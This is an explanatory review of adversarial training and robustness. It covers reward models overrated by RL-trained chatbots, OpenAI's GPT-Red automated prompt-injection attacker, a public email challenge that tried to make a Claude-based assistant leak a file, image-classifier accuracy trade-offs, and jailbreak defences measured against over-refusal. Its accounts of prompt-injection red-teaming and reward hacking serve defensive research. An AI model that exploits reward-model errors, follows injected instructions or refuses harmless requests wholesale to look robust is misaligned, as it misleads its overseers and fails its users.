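Reinforcement learning can act as an unintended adaptive attack on a reward model. It trains a chatbot to write answers that the reward model scores highly, so the chatbot can learn to write answers that the reward model overrates. Tamber and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B with an ordinary reward model and with one that had received their combined adversarial training. In one setting, a language-model judge preferred the chatbot trained with the adversarially trained reward model in 46.1% of comparisons and the other chatbot in 39.9%. In another, the figures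 were 46.3% and 42.6%. The gains are small, but they suggest that the protection extends to errors that the chatbot finds during reinforcement learning. Judge preferences are only indirect evidence of this, since a reward model can also improve in other ways.

Developers report larger gains from training against a strong attacker. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes training an attack model, also called GPT-Red, alongside a varied group of defending models. The attacker earned rewards for causing failures, such as making a model follow an injected instruction, while the defenders earned them for resisting the attack and completing their original task. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find stronger and more varied attacks.

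OpenAI then trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks. One version of that model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. The test used new scenarios but the same attacker as the training, so it doesn't show how well the model would resist other attackers.

The 0.05% is also an average over single attempts, whereas a real attacker needs to succeed only once. If each attempt independently had a 0.05% chance of success, an attacker making 1,000 attempts would have a 39% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, because some situations are easier to exploit than others, but the 0.05% still isn't comparable with a success rate for attackers allowed many tries.

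OpenAI also reports that a class of attack discovered by an early version of GPT-Red succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 and less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. On OpenAI's hardest test of direct prompt injection, GPT-5.6 Sol failed one sixth as often as the company's best model from four months earlier. Successive models had trained on attacks from GPT-Red's predecessors, so the first result probably shows protection against a known weakness. The models also differed in other ways, so it is hard to say how much of either improvement came from adversarial training.

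GPT-Red seems to be a strong attacker. In one set of scenarios it hadn't trained on, it found successful attacks against GPT-5.1 in 84% of cases, compared with 13% for human testers. Nasr and colleagues found the opposite in 2025, when people outperformed the automated search.

A small public experiment also found no successful attacks, though it wasn't a strong test. In *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant*, Irarrázaval (2026) invited people to email an AI assistant and try to make it reveal a secret file. The assistant used Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had trained to resist prompt injection. More than 2,000 people sent over 6,000 emails, and the file never leaked.

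The assistant had instructions not to reply, so attackers got little feedback to improve their attacks. Its prompt also prohibited revealing the file in response to an email. After about 500 emails, the assistant noted that it was probably facing a security exercise. Irarrázaval didn't test a model without Anthropic's training, so the result can't show how much the training contributed.

### An experiment that could decide between the views

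A decisive experiment would train several versions of one model that differ only in their perturbations. The first would train on perturbed embeddings, with the perturbation budget chosen on separate data. The second would train on word changes from a search that is repeatedly rerun against the current model, the third on a fixed set of attacks collected before training, and the fourth on both embedding perturbations and updated word changes. A control would train on the same texts without perturbations. All versions would use the same requests and amount of computation, and they should answer about the same share of harmless requests, so that none appears more robust only because it refuses more.

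The researchers would exclude some kinds of change, such as inserted content and translation, from all training. They would first test every version of the model on these changes with fixed attacks. Then they would train a new attacker against each version, allowing it to use any kind of change, until more training no longer raised its success rate. People should also attack the models. The researchers should report how the success rate of attacks rises with the number of attempts.

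The test would need about 350 independent tasks for each version, far more than 40, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 30% and 40%.

If perturbing embeddings makes a model stable in general, the version trained that way should resist the excluded changes about as well as the combined version, even when the attacker adapts. If Nasr and colleagues are right, the version trained on the fixed collection should fail against the new attackers, while the version trained with the updated word search should resist word changes but not inserted content or translation. If variety matters most, the combined version should do best, and adding an excluded kind of change to its training should remove a weakness that more examples of the old kinds did not.

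## What stability costs in accuracy, helpfulness and computing

Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network misclassified 12.7% of unaltered photographs, while an ordinarily trained network of the same design misclassified 4.8%. Some researchers argue that this loss of accuracy can be unavoidable, while others blame limited data or current training methods.

### The case that accuracy has to fall

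Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a task on which no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust. The label y is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and each input has two kinds of feature:

- One strong feature equals y with probability p, say 95%, and −y otherwise.
- Each of d weak features follows a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small.

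When d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, the sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 51% of the time. But the average of the weak features has a mean of 0.03y and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign is right 99.9% of the time. Ordinary training therefore relies on the weak features. An attacker who can change every feature by 0.06 can shift that mean from 0.03y to −0.03y, which makes the classifier almost always wrong. The same change barely affects the strong feature.

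When the strong feature and the weak ones disagree, a classifier can compromise by following the strong feature in a share q of cases. On clean inputs, they disagree when the strong feature is wrong, so the clean error is about 0.05q. Under attack, the weak features point the wrong way, so they disagree with the strong feature when it is right, and robust accuracy is about 0.95q. With q = 0.2, the classifier has 99% clean accuracy and 19% robust accuracy. With q = 1, both are 95%. Tsipras and colleagues proved that no classifier can improve on this trade-off, even with unlimited training data. If the clean error is δ, robust accuracy is at most δp/(1 − p), which is 19δ here.

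Linear classifiers on MNIST behaved similarly. Ordinary training gave weight even to pixels that hardly predicted the digit, while adversarial training gave them none. Ordinary training on only the more predictive pixels also produced a robust classifier, and adding the other pixels raised accuracy but lowered robustness.

*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) objects that the attack in the constructed task doesn't produce proper adversarial examples. The attack gives an input the weak features of the other class, which are the best evidence available, so even someone who knew all the probabilities would change their answer if they saw only the changed input. Accuracy and robustness conflict here because the perturbation budget is large enough to change the most likely label, as in the striped interval that illustrates TRADES.

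### The case that the loss comes from limited data

*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) tested whether this happens with real images by measuring the distance between images of different classes. The closest such pair in the CIFAR-10 training set are 0.212 apart in max norm, about seven times the usual perturbation budget of 0.031. In all four datasets tested, the smallest distance between classes was more than twice the budget, excluding a few duplicate or very noisy images.

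If classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier can be perfectly accurate and withstand any perturbation smaller than r by picking the class that contains the nearest image. A perturbed image is still less than r from its own class and more than r from every other.

But building this classifier would require knowing every image that each class could contain, so the proof doesn't provide a way to train one. The distances also don't show what the images in between look like. Bartoldson and colleagues found that attacks within the usual size limit sometimes produced images that no longer clearly matched their label.

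Yang and colleagues blame current training methods for the loss of accuracy, because robust networks do much better on training images than on test images. Adding dropout to TRADES and a related method narrowed this difference and raised both clean and robust accuracy.

Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (*Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, 2020) found that the loss of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 shrinks as the training set grows. They also showed how extra examples, even correctly labeled ones, can reduce accuracy when data are scarce.

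Suppose the true output is 1 · x₁ + 0 · x₂, and a model starts with weights of (0, 0). It is then trained on one correct example, the input (1, 1) with output 1. The smallest weights that fit are (0.5, 0.5), so the first weight moves closer to its true value and the second moves further away. If x₁ has a variance of 1 in the test data and x₂ has a variance of 10, the average squared error rises from 1 to 0.25 + 2.5 = 2.75. More examples would determine both weights and remove the error. Adversarial training may do similar harm by making a network fit many perturbed copies of too few images.

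One remedy is robust self-training. An ordinary classifier labels a large set of unlabeled images, and a new network then trains on clean and perturbed versions of all the images. Raghunathan and colleagues used 500,000 unlabeled images. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10, with robust accuracy measured against 20-step PGD.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 0.8% |
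| Ordinary, with unlabeled images | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| PGD | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| PGD, with robust self-training | 91.8% | 58.5% |
| TRADES | 84.0% | 55.4% |
| TRADES, with robust self-training | 89.7% | 63.1% |

Self-training recovered more than half of the accuracy that PGD training had lost. But ordinary training also benefits from the unlabeled images, and an ordinarily trained network that used them was still 4.6 points more accurate than the robust network. Raghunathan and colleagues proved that self-training eliminates the loss of accuracy completely, but only for linear regression with noiseless outputs and, in effect, unlimited unlabeled data.

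The two cases may both be right, for perturbations of different sizes. Raghunathan and colleagues describe a 2020 analysis by Min and colleagues in which the loss of accuracy persists even with unlimited data if perturbations can change the right answer. With smaller perturbations, the loss of accuracy first grows with the amount of data and then shrinks to zero. This could also explain why Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training improved clean accuracy when there were few images and reduced it when there were more, whereas Raghunathan and colleagues saw the harm shrink with more data.

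### Where image classifiers stand

The next table shows that the gap between clean and robust accuracy is still large. The CIFAR figures are the best on RobustBench as of April 2026. The ImageNet figures come from *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026). That study tested four leading networks on only 1,000 images, so their robust accuracies are uncertain by about three points either way. All robust accuracies are against AutoAttack.

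| Dataset and max-norm budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 93.7% | 73.7% | 20.0 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 75.2% | 42.7% | 32.6 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 79.7% | 62.3% | 17.4 |

RobustBench has corrected the robust accuracy of the CIFAR-10 network with Amini and colleagues' averaging operator from 75.28% to 73.10%, after an attack that replaced the operator with a smooth approximation when computing gradients. The network without the operator now holds the CIFAR-10 record again. The operator's apparent gains on another CIFAR-10 network and a CIFAR-100 network also disappeared, so they came from gradient masking.

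Bunzel found that robust networks were on average 7.9 percentage points less accurate on clean images than ordinary networks of the same design on CIFAR-10, 14.0 points on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 points on ImageNet. With a weaker Euclidean budget on CIFAR-10, the average gap was 4.0 points. The ordinary accuracies come from other publications with different training recipes, so these figures don't isolate the effect of adversarial training. The averages also include many older networks. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 networks average 93.7% on clean images, still below the 99.5% of the best ordinary network.

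Developers can give up some robustness to recover accuracy. One system on RobustBench combines a robust network with an ordinary one and reaches 95.2% on clean images, but its robust accuracy is 68.1%.

Tsipras and colleagues suggested that robust networks have a compensating benefit, because they rely on features closer to those people use. Reznik and colleagues tested this with generated images on which two robust networks confidently disagreed, such as one seeing a lion and the other a race car. Each of the four networks matched people's choices about half the time, but the two networks compared on each image always gave opposite answers, so their average agreement with people had to be 50%. The results for 17 other robust networks are more informative. These networks matched people's choices 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time.

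### Why embedding perturbations can raise accuracy on text

Perturbing embeddings raised accuracy in most of the text experiments above. Possible reasons are smaller perturbation budgets, pretraining and small fine-tuning sets.

Tsipras and colleagues found that clean accuracy on full image datasets fell as the adversary's budget grew. Image benchmarks fix the budget in advance, whereas developers of text regularisers usually pick whichever budget works best on ordinary data. Tamber and colleagues chose the embedding budget that gave the lowest loss on their development data, and their weaker and stronger settings also had to beat ordinary training on that data. Budgets chosen this way are unlikely to lower accuracy. But a small budget can't fully explain why adversarial training can leave accuracy on text intact, because FreeLB++ put no limit on the perturbation's size and still raised clean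 accuracy on both AG News and IMDB.

Adversarial training doesn't seem to need pretraining to improve a language model. Wang, Gong and Liu improved models that they trained on small text collections without pretraining. On images, pretraining doesn't always prevent a loss of accuracy. A 2019 network on RobustBench that combined pretraining with adversarial training classifies 87.1% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 94.8% for an ordinary network of the same design.

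Tsipras and colleagues tested the effect of training-set size, but only on images. Adversarial training improved clean accuracy when examples were scarce, mostly on MNIST and less so on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. SMART's results on text fit this pattern, since accuracy rose much more on the small RTE dataset than on MNLI. But accuracy still rose on MNLI, which has almost eight times as many training examples as CIFAR-10. A small training set may increase the benefit, but it doesn't explain why accuracy doesn't fall on larger text datasets.

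The kind of perturbation may matter more than whether the input is an image or text. Raghunathan and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on the worst of ten random rotations and shifts of each image. Clean accuracy rose from 94.6% to 95.0%, and accuracy under the worst rotations and shifts rose from 0.2% to 73.9%. On text, all three of Altinisik and colleagues' word-swapping methods lowered clean accuracy. Rotations and modest embedding perturbations may leave most of the useful evidence intact, while pixel attacks and word swaps remove some of it. Researchers could test this conjecture by training one text model with several fixed budgets, with and without pretraining, on increasingly large parts of the same dataset.

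### Refusals and lost ability in generative models

Unlike a classifier, which always has to choose a class, a chatbot can avoid harmful answers by refusing to respond. Jailbreaks would have an attack success rate of 0% against a chatbot that refused every request, so a test that used only attacks would rank that chatbot first even though it would be useless.

The next table adds two such extreme models to Akhondzadeh and colleagues' results for Qwen2.5-14B. The last column is the sum of the two percentages minus 100, so a model that treats all requests alike scores zero.

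| Model | Harmful requests that no attack broke | Safe prompts answered | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything (hypothetical) | 100% | 0% | 0 |
| Answers everything (hypothetical) | 0% | 100% | 0 |
| Original Qwen | 0% | 84.0% | −16 |
| DAT | 56% | 50.0% | 6 |
| ASD | 86% | 31.2% | 17 |
| DAT, then ASD | 99% | 35.2% | 34 |

On this score, DAT is only slightly better than a model that refuses everything. The score is crude because it gives both columns equal weight, although most users never make a harmful request. It also compares harmful requests under many attacks with unaltered safe prompts. Those safe prompts come from XSTest and are designed to look harmful, so these models would refuse far fewer everyday requests.

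Other studies measure helpfulness in ways that aren't comparable. Xhonneux and colleagues used 40 harmless commands phrased like the harmful ones in training. To measure refusals after BCT and ACT, Irpan and colleagues used prompts that look dangerous. Small samples also make the results less precise. If a model answers 72.5% of requests, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points either way with 40 requests and about 6 with 250. A fairer comparison would first match the models' willingness to answer harmless requests, as Hu and colleagues did in one of their tests.

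General ability needs to be tested separately from excess refusals. Multiple-choice knowledge tests can detect lost knowledge or reasoning, and ACT, for example, lowered reasoning models' MMLU accuracy. But these tests can miss excess refusals, as Xhonneux and colleagues found. Win rates against another chatbot mix the two problems, because a judge will usually mark down both a needless refusal and a poor answer. When Fu and Wang's changes to CAT made Llama 3.1 win fewer comparisons, the win rate alone couldn't show which problem caused the drop.

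Tamber and colleagues note that continuous adversarial training and MixAT often make generative models less effective at ordinary tasks, but their own adversarial training could improve the scoring models they studied. A scoring model has to give every text a score, so it can't become more robust by refusing.

### The cost of searching for perturbations

Each step of PGD requires a forward pass and a backward pass, about as much computation as an ordinary training step. Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019) therefore estimate in *Adversarial Training for Free!* that training with K PGD steps before each weight update takes about K + 1 times as much computation as ordinary training, or about 11 times as much with ten steps.

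Bartoldson and colleagues put the computation for ten-step training at nine times that of ordinary training. They may be counting a search step as about a third less work than an ordinary step, because it doesn't need the gradient for the weights. Ten search steps and an update then take 7.7 times as much computation as ordinary training, and the extra predictions on clean images that TRADES requires raise this to about nine.

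Shafahi and colleagues' "free" training (FreeAT), which preceded FreeLB, avoids separate search steps by using each backpropagation to update both the network's weights and the perturbation. It trains on the same batch m times in a row to give each perturbation time to develop, then carries the perturbation over to the next batch. To keep the total number of updates the same, it divides the number of passes through the data by m, so 200 passes become 25 when m = 8.

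Raising m, the number of times each batch is repeated, from 2 to 8 increased robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 33.9% to 46.8% but lowered clean accuracy from 91.5% to 86.0%.

In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) returned to the single-step fast gradient sign method. They started from a random perturbation within the budget, took a step slightly larger than ε, and clipped the result to the budget. This takes about twice as much computation as ordinary training. They also used standard techniques to speed up training, such as lower-precision arithmetic and a learning rate that rises and then falls.

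The first three rows of the table come from Shafahi and colleagues and the last three from Wong and colleagues, who used a stronger version of PGD to measure robust accuracy.

| CIFAR-10 training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.0% | 0.0% | 780 |
| Free, m = 8 | 86.0% | 46.8% | 785 |
| PGD, 7 steps | 87.3% | 45.8% | 5,418 |
| Free, with faster recipe | 78.4% | 46.2% | 21 |
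| PGD, 7 steps, with faster recipe | 82.5% | 50.7% | 69 |
| One step, with faster recipe | 83.8% | 46.1% | 12 |

Most of the time saved came from the faster recipe, which also cut seven-step PGD training from days to 69 minutes. One-step training was another 5.7 times faster, but its robust accuracy was 4.6 points lower.

### The sudden collapse of one-step training

One-step training can fail without warning, a failure that Wong and colleagues call catastrophic overfitting. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) describes a run in which accuracy against ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% in one pass through the data. The network still resisted the one-step attack used in training, so the problem did not show up in the training loss.

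A single gradient step finds the worst perturbation only if the loss is roughly linear across the range of allowed perturbations. A network can learn to classify the images produced by that step correctly while remaining vulnerable to other perturbations. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) argues that starting the step from a random point helps because it makes the final perturbation shorter on average, and the linear approximation is more accurate over shorter distances.

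This fits Wong and colleagues' results. Robust accuracy was 44.0% with a random start and a step of ε. It was 0.0% with a random start and a step of 2ε, the same as with a step of ε from the clean image. A step of 2ε always ends at the edge of the budget, wherever it starts, so the random start doesn't shorten the perturbation.

A random start doesn't fully prevent the collapse. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* found that it returns with larger perturbations. In *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022), a random start only delayed the collapse from the 20th pass through the data to the 70th.

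Later work offers other explanations. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor. One-step attacks produce a narrow range of perturbations, so the network can learn to treat them as a trigger, much as in label leaking. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that a collapsed network has almost completely forgotten the features that several classes share. The paper measured this after the collapse, so the forgetting could be a result of the collapse rather than its cause.

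Developers can catch the collapse by regularly running a multi-step attack on validation images. The 2026 work on weight drift does this and, when robustness drops, resets the network to a running average of its earlier weights. The check takes little computation. One-step training needs about 100,000 forward and backward passes to go through CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images once, and a ten-step attack on 1,000 validation images adds about 10,000.
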